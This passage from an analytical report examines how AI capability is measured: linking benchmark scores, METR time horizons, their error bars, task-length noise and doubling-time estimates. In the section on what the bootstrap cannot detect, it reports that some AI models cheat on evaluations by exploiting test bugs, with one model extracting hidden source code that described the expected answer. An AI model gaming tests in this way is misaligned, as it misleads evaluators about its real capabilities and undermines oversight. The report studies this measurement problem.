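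In the first example, the gaps from the four benchmarks had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The gap from a fifth benchmark should typically fall within about 4.4 points of the average, a range that includes both the variation between benchmarks and the error in the average. A miss of 4 points would therefore be unremarkable, but a miss of 15 would suggest that the fifth benchmark measures something else or that the link is wrong. Adding more bridges makes the average more precise but leaves the next benchmark almost as hard to predict. Neuhof and Benjamini draw the same distinction for rankings, and their intervals for a new task stayed about as wide when they added more tasks.

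Hiding randomly chosen scores is a weaker test, because the fit can still use the AI model's other results and the benchmark's scores for similar systems. Ho and colleagues ran this test and found a typical error of about 10 percentage points, similar for both curve shapes. A more demanding test would hide all the scores of old AI models on new benchmarks at once, so that the prediction has to rely on the link.

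A forecast of later progress can be wrong even if the links are perfect, so its error doesn't measure linking error. For example, a line fitted to the leading AI models up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, became common.

### Converting index scores to time horizons

Time horizons offer an outside check, because METR measures them with its own tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted this conversion to about 60% of the AI models that had both measurements:

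time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

They tested it on the remaining 40%, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75%, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath scores explained 97%, but that figure is based on only about ten AI models.

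Even at 85%, errors can be large. If the time horizons in the sample had a standard deviation of three doublings, a typical prediction would be off by a factor of 2.2. The test also used randomly chosen AI models, so most had close neighbours in the data used for the fit, which made them easier to predict than a system more capable than any before it.

Converting index scores to time horizons turns small errors on the index into large errors in hours. At 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, the rough rate when the ECI was launched, a linking error of 2 points gives a 95% range from 42% below the predicted time horizon to 72% above it. A growth rate of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling time of 4.1 months, and the wider interval estimated above, 0.40 to 0.70 units a year, corresponds to 5.6 to 3.2 months.

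Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how much depends on the conversion. On a chart of Anthropic's AECI, it scored about 161, against 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. There are at least three ways to turn the 8-point gain into a forecast:

- At 5 points per doubling, the gain is 1.6 doublings, which gives 36 hours.
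- At the earlier AECI trend of 15.7 points a year, it is about six months of progress. With time horizons doubling every three months, this gives about 49 hours.
- One forecast at the time instead used Anthropic's estimate that growth after Opus 4.6 was 4.28 times as fast as before. Two months at that pace equal 8.6 months of earlier progress, or 2.9 doublings, which gives 87 hours.

The highest forecast used a growth rate based on a single jump. That rate implied a gain of 11 points in two months, but the chart shows a gain of only 8.

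METR's later measurements favour the lower figures. Its November 2026 update put the longest time horizon of any public AI model at 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. The comparison is indirect because Mythos Preview was not publicly released, but the update includes public models that came out months after Mythos Preview. Ordinary errors in the index, the conversion and the 12-hour starting point could explain the gap between METR's figure and the 36-hour forecast, but the 87-hour forecast is more than three times METR's figure.

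## What do the error bars on AI time horizons include?

METR's error bars show how much a time horizon could change with other tasks, or with other attempts at the same tasks. They therefore include both sampling error and the linking error that comes from the choice of tasks, which PISA's current figure mostly omits. They leave out errors in the human completion times and the effect of METR's decisions about how to score suspicious attempts.

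### From success rates to a time horizon

METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, fitted this formula separately to each AI model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log horizon − log task length)))

METR's formula resembles the two-parameter formula from item response theory, but it measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, rather than estimating difficulty from the AI results. The slope also varies by AI model rather than by task, so each AI model has two unknowns, its horizon and slope.

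Suppose an AI model succeeds in two thirds of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and a fifth of its attempts at 4-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 2 to 1 on the shorter tasks and 1 to 4 on the longer ones. The longer tasks take eight times as long and the odds are one eighth as high, so the odds halve whenever the task length doubles. With natural logarithms, that is a slope of 1. The odds are even at 1 hour, which is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the original paper, had almost exactly this curve, with horizons of 59 and 15 minutes.

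Both horizons come from one curve, so they are not independent measurements. If the AI model in the example improved only on the 4-hour tasks, succeeding at a third of them instead of a fifth, the curve would flatten. The 50% horizon would rise to 85 minutes, but the 80% horizon would fall to 11 minutes, even though the AI model had not become worse at anything. METR acknowledges this problem in a note on the limitations of time horizons.

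METR gives less weight to tasks from the same family, such as making crosswords of different sizes. It weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The 66 shortest tasks in TH1, the original suite, come from only five families. If those families were equally large, the 66 tasks together would count as much as about 18 unrelated ones.

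### Redrawing families, tasks and attempts

The bootstrap in the original paper has three levels:

1. Draw task families with replacement.
2. Within each of those families, draw tasks with replacement.
3. For each of those tasks, draw from the AI model's attempts with replacement.

METR then refits the curve and calculates the horizon from it. It repeats this process 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Redrawing families and tasks is like redrawing reading passages and the questions about them. Redrawing attempts accounts for sampling error.

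Each draw contains a different mix of tasks, so the weights of the runs must also be recalculated for each draw. METR's program at one point failed to do this. One of its maintainers fixed the problem in 20 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues then used it as a test for three AI models, which failed all 15 of their attempts.

Repeated attempts at the same task add much less information than one would expect from their number. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that among tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

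Suppose there are 12 such tasks with six attempts at each, and GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks where its results vary. Its average success rate is 50%, with a standard error of 12.3 percentage points. Unlimited attempts at the same tasks would only reduce the standard error to 11.8 points, so nearly all of the error comes from the choice of tasks. An analyst who treated the 72 attempts as independent would report a standard error of 5.9 points, less than half the correct figure.

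Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by 26 AI models were all successes or all failures. If attempts were independent once the task's length was known, the share would be about 60%.

With a slope of 1, an error of 12.3 points near a 50% success rate changes the horizon by a factor of about 1.6, so the 95% interval would extend by a factor of 2.6 in each direction. Results on shorter and longer tasks narrow this interval somewhat. METR's note gives the usual error as about a factor of 2 in each direction.

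### Why do the intervals widen near the end of a suite?

The intervals for recent AI models are wider than that. METR's note gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives those for Claude Opus 4.6. METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

| AI model | METR added it | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
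|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 6 |

An error of a factor of 2 each way would give a ratio of 4 in the last column.

Tasks provide the most information about an AI model's horizon when the model succeeds about half the time. METR's TH1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 82 tasks that take humans less than four minutes, and Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of its attempts at them. Each of those attempts provides only about 8% as much information as an attempt at a task with even odds (0.98 × 0.02, against 0.5 × 0.5). Only a few dozen of the suite's 228 tasks are therefore informative about the newest AI models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), even this enlarged suite was nearly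 saturated by February 2026.

The intervals also become lopsided. Suppose the only informative tasks take 16 hours and the slope is 1. A success rate of 70% then implies a horizon of 37 hours. If another set of equally long tasks had moved the success rate by 20 points, the horizon would be 16 hours at 50%, lower by a factor of 2.3, or 144 hours at 90%, higher by a factor of 3.9.

Mythos Preview has a narrower interval than Opus 4.6 and a lower upper limit (55 hours compared with 66), despite its longer horizon. Both limits are extrapolations, because the longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours. A somewhat steeper fitted curve for Mythos Preview would be enough to produce the narrower interval, so it probably doesn't reflect better measurement. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1. Of the three earlier forecasts for Mythos Preview, those of 36 and 49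 hours fall within METR's interval. The forecast of 87 hours falls outside it, but an extrapolated upper limit is weak evidence against that forecast.

The lengths of the longest tasks are also less certain. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 have no valid human timing and rely on an expert's estimate instead. METR timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

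### Errors that AI models share

METR tests all the AI models on the same tasks. If a suite happens to contain 2-hour tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model with a horizon near 2 hours will look more capable than it is. The intervals on METR's chart include this shared error, so two models' intervals can overlap widely even when one model is clearly ahead.

Suppose an older AI model has a horizon of 1 hour and a newer one has a horizon of 2 hours, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.6 doublings. The 95% intervals are 27 minutes to 2 h 16 min and 53 minutes to 4 h 31 min. How sure we can be of the newer AI model's lead depends on the correlation between the two errors:

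| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the difference (doublings) | 95% interval for the ratio of the horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.6 to 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.8 to 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 1.2 to 3.3 |

The two individual intervals are the same in every row, but only in the last row is the lead statistically significant.

Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between pairs of AI models' success rates across tasks. Part of this arises because long tasks are harder for every model. When they adjusted for task length, the correlation fell to 0.40. That average includes pairs of very different models, so two leading systems from the same year may share more of their errors.

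According to METR's note, the error bars for comparisons between AI models are only "a bit smaller" than those for single AI models, and it makes little sense to care whether an AI model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The chart alone can't show whether even a twofold lead is real. As with the ECI, an analyst with the underlying data can judge this better by comparing the two AI models within each bootstrap draw.

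### The interval on the doubling time

The original paper estimated a doubling time of 212 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The estimate comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against the AI models' release dates. The interval comes from the same three-level bootstrap, in which each draw of tasks gives a new set of horizons and therefore a new line.

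This accounts for shared errors, which the individual intervals can't. If every task were twice as easy for AI as its length suggests, all the horizons would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one AI model. Drawing the steepest and flattest lines that fit through the error bars would usually exaggerate the uncertainty in the slope.

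Treating the error bars as independent can also understate the uncertainty in the trend. Horizons are estimated from short tasks for old AI models and from long tasks for new ones. If the long tasks are easier for AI than their human times suggest, the horizons of all the recent models will be too long, and including more of these models will not average the error away.

This matters more when the trend is shorter. Suppose horizons double ten times in 70 months, but an error in the long tasks adds an eleventh doubling. The estimated doubling time falls from 7.0 to 6.4 months. If the same error affected a one-year trend with two real doublings, the estimate would fall from 6 months to 4. The original paper also fitted a trend to 2024 and 2025 alone, but expressed much less confidence in it, partly because it included only six AI models.

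The published interval shows how the trend might differ if the tasks changed but the AI models stayed the same. In a separate analysis, Kwa and colleagues resampled the AI models, changed the weights and the penalty on extreme values, and added random noise to the human times. The choice of tasks and the variation between attempts contributed most of the uncertainty in their forecast of when AI would reach a one-month horizon.

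### What can't the bootstrap detect?

Some AI models cheat, for example by exploiting a bug in the test instead of solving the task. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to find such attempts, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR finalises the scores. The bootstrap assumes those scores are correct.

METR (2026) found that the measured horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June 2026, depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public AI model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

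Suppose an AI model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, with ten honest successes, four cheats and six failures, and the slope is again 1. If the cheats count as failures, the success rate is 50% and the horizon is 16 hours. Excluding the cheats gives 62.5% and 27 hours, and counting them as successes gives 70% and 37 hours. Each rule would have its own error bars, and none would include the difference between the rules.

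The bootstrap also treats each task's human time as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%. The bootstrap assumes that the shape of the curve is correct, too. When Nguyen and Fithian changed the shape, some horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

### Three suites inside TH1

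METR's scale has needed links from the start, because TH1 joins three sets of tasks. The sets are 66 tasks of up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks of between one minute and about 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research tasks that METR counts as eight hours each.

The task sets are linked by human completion time, but METR measured it differently in each. For the shortest tasks, its own staff used a web app that started the clock after they had read the general instructions. Outside contractors did the longer software tasks, and their times included reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. In a small sample of recordings, these steps took between 25% and 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. If they took half of a 10-minute task, only 5 minutes went to the kind of work METR timed in the shortest set, a difference of one doubling. For the research tasks,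 METR set a time limit of eight hours and based the passing score on what people typically achieved by then.

AI success rates jump at the boundary between the shortest tasks and the rest, but the trend seems to hold despite this. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 191 days when they excluded the shortest tasks and used only AI models released since 2023. That is close to the 212 days for the whole period. The comparison is a useful check on the link, although AI models from different years may also have improved at different rates.

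### From TH1 to TH1.1

TH1.1 increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also removed some flawed tasks. The research tasks with the eight-hour limit make up half of the 14 long tasks in TH1, so the old suite provided very little evidence about horizons longer than eight hours.

METR's estimate of the pace of progress rose considerably after the change, which means that newer AI models' estimated horizons increased relative to those of older ones. At the lower end, for example, the original paper placed GPT-4 among models with horizons of 5 to 30 minutes, but Nguyen and Fithian estimate about 4 minutes on TH1.1. They use a version of METR's formula with one slope for all models.

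This pattern may have arisen because TH1 had so few long tasks that it underestimated the newest AI models, or because the lengths METR assigned to the new long tasks are too high. If experts overestimated those lengths by 50%, horizons that depend on them would be about 50% too long, while GPT-4's would hardly change. METR says more generally in its note that systematic errors in the lengths of long tasks could make it misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

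Even without such errors, changing the tasks will move the horizons. Robitzsch's formula for tests that share only some of their questions gives a rough idea of how much, if AI models replace countries and tasks replace questions. Suppose the difficulty of equally long tasks varies for an AI model with a standard deviation of two doublings, and its horizon depends only on tasks of eight hours or more. If the new suite's 31 long tasks include all 14 from the old suite, the standard error of the change in horizon is 0.40 doublings, a factor of 1.3. If the suites shared no long tasks, it would be 0.64 doublings, a factor of 1.6. Keeping old tasks in a new suite therefore makes the two sets of results more comparable, even if some of those tasks have become too easy to be worth including otherwise.

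The oldest AI models are hard to link in any other way because developers withdraw them. For TH1, METR could no longer run the original GPT-3, so it used a later substitute that OpenAI described as equivalent. GPT-2 couldn't handle enough text for METR's agent software, so METR gave it a score of zero on all the longer tasks without running it. This was reasonable, since the much more capable GPT-3 substitute also scored zero. But new long tasks can't improve the measurement of either model.

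### Joining TH1.1 to TH2

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on TH2, a suite of newer and harder tasks, and estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an error of 0.64 doublings in joining two suites equals 2.3 months of progress. If a chart shows older AI models on one suite and newer ones on the other, a reader could mistake that error for a burst of progress or a slowdown.

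The best published time horizon rose from 16 hours for Mythos Preview in May to 27 hours for the best public AI model in November, which is only about three quarters of a doubling. At the estimated rate, six months would have given 1.7 doublings and a horizon of about 51 hours. This doesn't show that progress slowed, because Mythos Preview may have been ahead of the public AI models of its time, its true horizon could have been well below 16 hours, and the new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks that take humans equally long.

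AI models that take both suites can help separate these explanations. Suppose five of them have horizons that are shorter on the new suite by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 doublings. The average shift is 0.3 doublings, with a standard error of 0.07 if the five are independent. Adding 0.3 doublings to every result on the new suite would remove the step from the chart. But the corrected figures would be on the old suite's scale, so they would no longer be the human times of the new suite's tasks.

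The correction may also fail for the newest systems, where it matters most. An AI model can link the two suites only if both have enough tasks near its horizon, and TH1.1 has few tasks hard enough for the newest systems. A shift measured with AI models with horizons of 2 to 10 hours might not apply at 27 hours, because the results there depend on different tasks.

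## How far do time horizons and doubling times move when the analysis changes?

Reasonable changes to the analysis can lower the time horizon of a leading AI model by 40%, but they usually move the doubling time by less than 10%. Many of the errors lengthen every horizon by a similar factor, which doesn't change how long a doubling takes.

Resampling tasks can't measure errors from the task lengths or the assumed shape of the success curve, because every resample keeps both the same. To measure the effect of these errors, an analyst has to change the lengths or the curve and repeat the calculation.

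### Level errors and slope errors

An exponential trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log₂(horizon) = level + months / doubling time

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes the level of the trend but not the doubling time. It shifts every forecast date by the same amount, which is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of that factor. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a twofold error shifts the dates by 4.3 months and a tenfold error by 14 months.

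An error that grows with task length also changes the slope, because the horizons of newer AI models depend on longer tasks. Suppose METR's task lengths are right at 5 minutes but 50% too high at 16 hours, with the excess growing steadily in between. A real increase from 5 minutes to 16 hours is 7.6 doublings but would be measured as 8.2, so a true doubling time of 4.3 months would be measured as 4.0 months.

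It isn't always clear which kind of error is present. METR believes its human times are probably too long, because its contractors know less about the context of a task than someone who does similar work every day. If the missing context adds the same percentage to every task, only the level is wrong. If it adds a larger percentage to short tasks, where reading the instructions takes much of the time, progress has been faster than the chart indicates, and if it adds a larger percentage to long tasks, progress has been slower.

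### A fitting mistake and other curves

In a note of March 2026, METR tested how much its results depended on its own analytical choices. It had just corrected a mistake in its program, which until 3 March had penalised steep success curves and so made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of weak AI models and raised those of strong ones, which made growth look a little too fast. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%, or 0.3 doublings. On a trend covering six doublings, a 20% error at the recent end changes the doubling time by about 5%.

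The shape of the curve matters more. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet AI models occasionally fail them. Those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later for an AI model that succeeds on most of the suite. METR demonstrated this by editing the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task that takes humans less than 15 minutes. Although the edits only improved its results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

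METR then tried about ten other ways of estimating the curve. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, another gave all AI models the same slope, and another averaged the success rates on tasks of similar length. These alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The estimates for Opus 4.6 changed the most because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

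To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted each AI model's results on it. The version with a shared slope predicted best, so its estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, a little over 8 hours, is probably better than the estimate of 12 hours.

The note also tested whether public tasks had inflated the results. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, so AI models might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min. Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%.

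Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised the research tasks. METR suspects that the fall only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, which is plausible because the suite has so few long tasks. The bootstrap varies the choice of tasks, and 7 h 11 min falls within its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

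### Estimating the effect of noise by adding more

METR also estimated that about 80% of completion times from single human attempts are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and that about 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4.

Random errors of this size tend to lengthen the 50% horizons of the most capable AI models, for two reasons. The tasks listed as longest are disproportionately tasks whose length METR overestimated. The errors also weaken the measured relationship between length and success, which flattens the curve. When METR capped all task lengths at 8 hours as a crude check, recent 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

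It then used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the unknown errors from the data, but an analyst can add more errors of the same kind and see what happens:

1. Estimate the size of the existing errors. METR used a standard deviation of 0.78 in the natural logarithm of the time for one successful human attempt, and 1.05 for a researcher's estimate. For the average of n attempts, it divided 0.78 by √n.
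2. Add random errors to the task lengths and recalculate the horizon. METR did this 200 times for each amount of added noise, measured as a multiple λ of the variance already in the data.
3. Fit a curve to the results: horizon with added noise = observed horizon × exp(βλ).
4. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, where no noise would remain. The corrected horizon is the observed horizon × exp(−β).

The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 7 h 38 min, 36% below the original. On the fitted curve, doubling the noise multiplies the horizon by about 1.57, from 12 hours to almost 19, and removing the noise divides it by the same factor.

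The answer depends heavily on the shape of that curve, because no data exist with less noise than the real data. If the horizon instead rose by the same number of hours for each unit of noise, the corrected figure would be about 5 hours. In the simulations, doubling the noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%, so METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

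After the correction, four success curves gave similar horizons for Opus 4.6, between 6 h 49 min and 7 h 51 min. This suggests that the choice of curve matters less once noise is removed. The agreement doesn't make the correction more certain, because all four results rely on the same kind of extrapolation.

According to the note, noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of AI models before Opus 4.5. The correction therefore lowers only the recent end of the trend, and could greatly change a trend that covers a short period. The longest horizon rose from about 1 hour in early 2025 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 about a year later. Those two points alone give a doubling time of 3.3 months. If the later horizon was really 7 h 38 min, the doubling time was 4.1 months. The doubling time from a line fitted to many AI models would change less.

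### Human time says little between 2 and 30 minutes

All of these calculations assume that the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They related human time to difficulty for AI with a flexible curve, called a spline, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that a spline would be better than its own formula, but kept the formula partly because it was easy to understand.

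The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

An invented example shows how this could distort a trend. Suppose each doubling of human time adds 1 unit of difficulty outside the flat region but only 0.25 units inside it. If AI ability grows by 1 unit every 4 months, the horizon would go from 3 to 30 minutes in a little over 3 months, but from 30 minutes to 5 hours in 13 months. The chart would show a burst of progress and then a slowdown, even though ability had grown at a constant rate.

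METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) addresses a similar problem at the level of whole benchmarks. It excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the AI models, doubling task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's original suite, the average slope corresponds to a factor of about 1.8, so the software tasks as a whole pass easily, even though human time is a poor guide to difficulty within the flat region.

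Nguyen and Fithian's fuller statistical model also gives each task its own difficulty. It accounts for their finding that an AI model's repeated attempts at the same task agree far more often than they would if they were independent. Two AI models with the same general ability can have different strengths, so one may always solve a task that the other always fails. The statistical model therefore gives less weight to further attempts at the same task.

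The researchers tested their fits on task families they had left out. On all 12 measures of predictive accuracy, both their statistical models did better than METR's formula with a shared slope. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the most capable AI models, all three versions gave nearly the same results, so the flat region mainly affects the estimates for the GPT-4 era.

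They also found that METR's published horizons closely match a rescaled estimate of each AI model's ability that isn't converted into human time (R² = 0.996). METR's horizons match this estimate more closely than they match the improved horizons from the reanalysis. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on these tasks better than it measures human time. If so, a "doubling" is a fixed step in ability, which corresponds only roughly to twice the human time.

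This supports using the trend to measure a rate of progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and it can't be an assumption of the fit, which doesn't use release dates. But they warn that the relationship between time and difficulty may be different for tasks longer than those in TH1.1. If the relationship flattens again beyond 30 hours, horizons could suddenly rise much faster even if the pace of progress doesn't change.

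### Following the uncertainty through to the doubling time

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the doubling time. No variation of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%, which is 11 days for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The horizons were less stable than the doubling time. The reanalysis widened the intervals by 14%. It also included a scenario with a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times, which would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, equivalent to about four or five months of progress at recent rates. The doubling time barely changes because this error would shift all the horizons by roughly the same factor.

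Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successful times. If two people finish a task in 2 and 3 hours and two others give up after 6, METR lists the task as about 2.4 hours, though a typical person would need longer.

This correction moves horizons in the opposite direction from SIMEX. If both applied in full to Opus 4.6, its horizon would be roughly 10 to 11 hours, close to the original 12. Neither analysis combined the corrections, and their effects might not simply multiply. Still, the SIMEX result alone doesn't show that METR's horizons are too long.

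METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could bias the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. If so, METR's times for long tasks would be too short compared with its times for short ones, and it would underestimate the horizons of recent AI models. For example, if the people who did 16-hour tasks were 1.5 times as fast as those who did 5-minute tasks, the true doubling time would be 4.0 months when the measured one was 4.3.

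METR reports that the people it timed on software tasks had more experience than those it timed on machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks. But for most tasks of eight hours or more, METR relies on estimates instead of timed attempts. A consistent bias in those estimates could affect the slope at least as much as the choice of people to time.

### Exponential growth, or something faster?

A doubling time describes the whole trend only if growth is exponential. Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) tested this assumption with a Bayesian model that estimates task difficulty, AI ability and the trend together. The version of the model that assumed exponential growth gave a doubling time of 4.3 months on TH1.1, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

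Moss also fitted three other growth paths. A quadratic path speeds up, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating path eventually levels off. All four paths fitted the data about equally well but led to very different forecasts. The table gives the average forecast date at which AI models would have a 50% chance of completing a task, for two task lengths. The saturating path almost never reaches either length.

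| Growth path | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The estimate of 4.3 months is therefore reasonable as an average doubling time for the period, but the data can't show whether the doubling time will stay constant. METR defends its exponential trend on the grounds that it fitted results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend did. That rules out growth by a fixed number of minutes each year, but not mild acceleration. When a METR researcher suggested including the older AI models, Moss refitted the four trends with them, and they still fitted about equally well.

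Moss treated the human times as exact and acknowledged that this made the intervals too narrow. If the interval on the doubling time widened by 14%, as the intervals on the horizons did, it would be only slightly wider, at 3.6 to 5.2 months. A bias that grew with task length could distort the doubling time more.

The analysis disagreed with METR far more about 80% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, because some tasks are far harder than their length suggests. METR estimated 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR had overstated 80% horizons about tenfold. METR researchers replied that their method comes closer to describing a random task, and Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figure described a task of average difficulty. A statistician working with METR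 had built another Bayesian version, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models.

Even a disagreement this large has a limited effect on forecasts, because it is mostly a level error. Going from 0.8 to 21 minutes takes about 4.7 doublings, or 20 months at 4.3 months each. On the exponential path, Moss forecast 80% success on one-month tasks by February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty and by October 2030 for random tasks, which is also a 20-month difference.

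### A different definition can change the rate

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines an AI model's time horizon as the length of the longest tasks on which it is still more reliable than the humans METR tested. By this definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual 50% horizon over the same period.

The difference arises because humans also fail long tasks more often than short ones. The new horizon is the length at which the human and AI success curves cross. If the two curves are almost equally steep, a small improvement in the AI curve moves the crossing point a long way:

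doublings of the new horizon per doubling of the 50% horizon = 1 / (1 − steepness of human curve / steepness of AI curve)

If the human curve is 72% as steep as the AI curve, each ordinary doubling produces 3.6 doublings of the new horizon, which is the ratio of 6.8 to 1.9 months. If the curves became equally steep, they would no longer cross. This definition is useful for asking when AI models will overtake humans on these tasks, but its doubling time is not a correction to METR's.

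### Which doubling times hold up?

METR's headline estimates cover different periods and tasks.

| Estimate | AI models | Task suite | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 7.0 (5.6 to 8.2) |
| Moss, February 2026 | Those in the TH1.1 data | TH1.1 | 4.3 (3.7 to 5.1) |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Public AI models up to late 2026 | TH2, with newer and harder tasks | About 3.6 |

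The 7-month doubling time is robust as an average for 2019 to early 2025, but it doesn't describe the pace since then. The trend covers about ten doublings, so even if the latest time horizons were wrong by a factor of 2, the doubling time would still be between 6 and 8 months.

For the recent period, a doubling time of 3 to 5 months is a safer claim than exactly 3.6 months. If the newest estimate, 3.6 months, has the same relative uncertainty as Moss's, its interval is about 3.1 to 4.3 months. The choice of period alone can change the estimate by a similar amount. METR's estimate on TH1.1 was 4.3 months for AI models released since 2023, while *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the same suite, estimated the latest growth at about tenfold a year, which is a doubling time of 3.6 months.

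A simple comparison also supports this range. The longest time horizon rose from about 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or a doubling time of 4.2 months. If each horizon is uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction and the errors are independent, the interval for the doubling time is 3.2 to 6.0 months. This interval doesn't account for any systematic difference between the suites in how METR measured human times.

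Changing the tasks has affected the doubling time more than changing the calculations. The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 made recent progress look about 20% faster, twice the largest effect in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. METR likewise concluded in its March note that task choice was a more important source of uncertainty than statistical method.

Single results are much less reliable than the trend. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. After METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. But in November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, although it used a harder suite of tasks.

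For forecasts a few months ahead, error in the current horizon may matter more than error in the doubling time. If the current horizon is 27 hours, AI models would reach 100 hours in 6.8 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and in 8.1 months with a doubling time of 4.3 months. That is a difference of 1.3 months, whereas a twofold error in the current horizon would shift the date by about 4 months.

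## Does the claim that AI progress has sped up survive?

The evidence that AI progress sped up around 2024 is fairly good, though the size of the change is uncertain. The evidence for a further speed-up since October 2025 is strongest for Anthropic's models, whose progress METR estimates at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The estimate for all developers together is 1.4 times. Neither estimate is enough to determine whether Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, which is a threshold in the company's policy.

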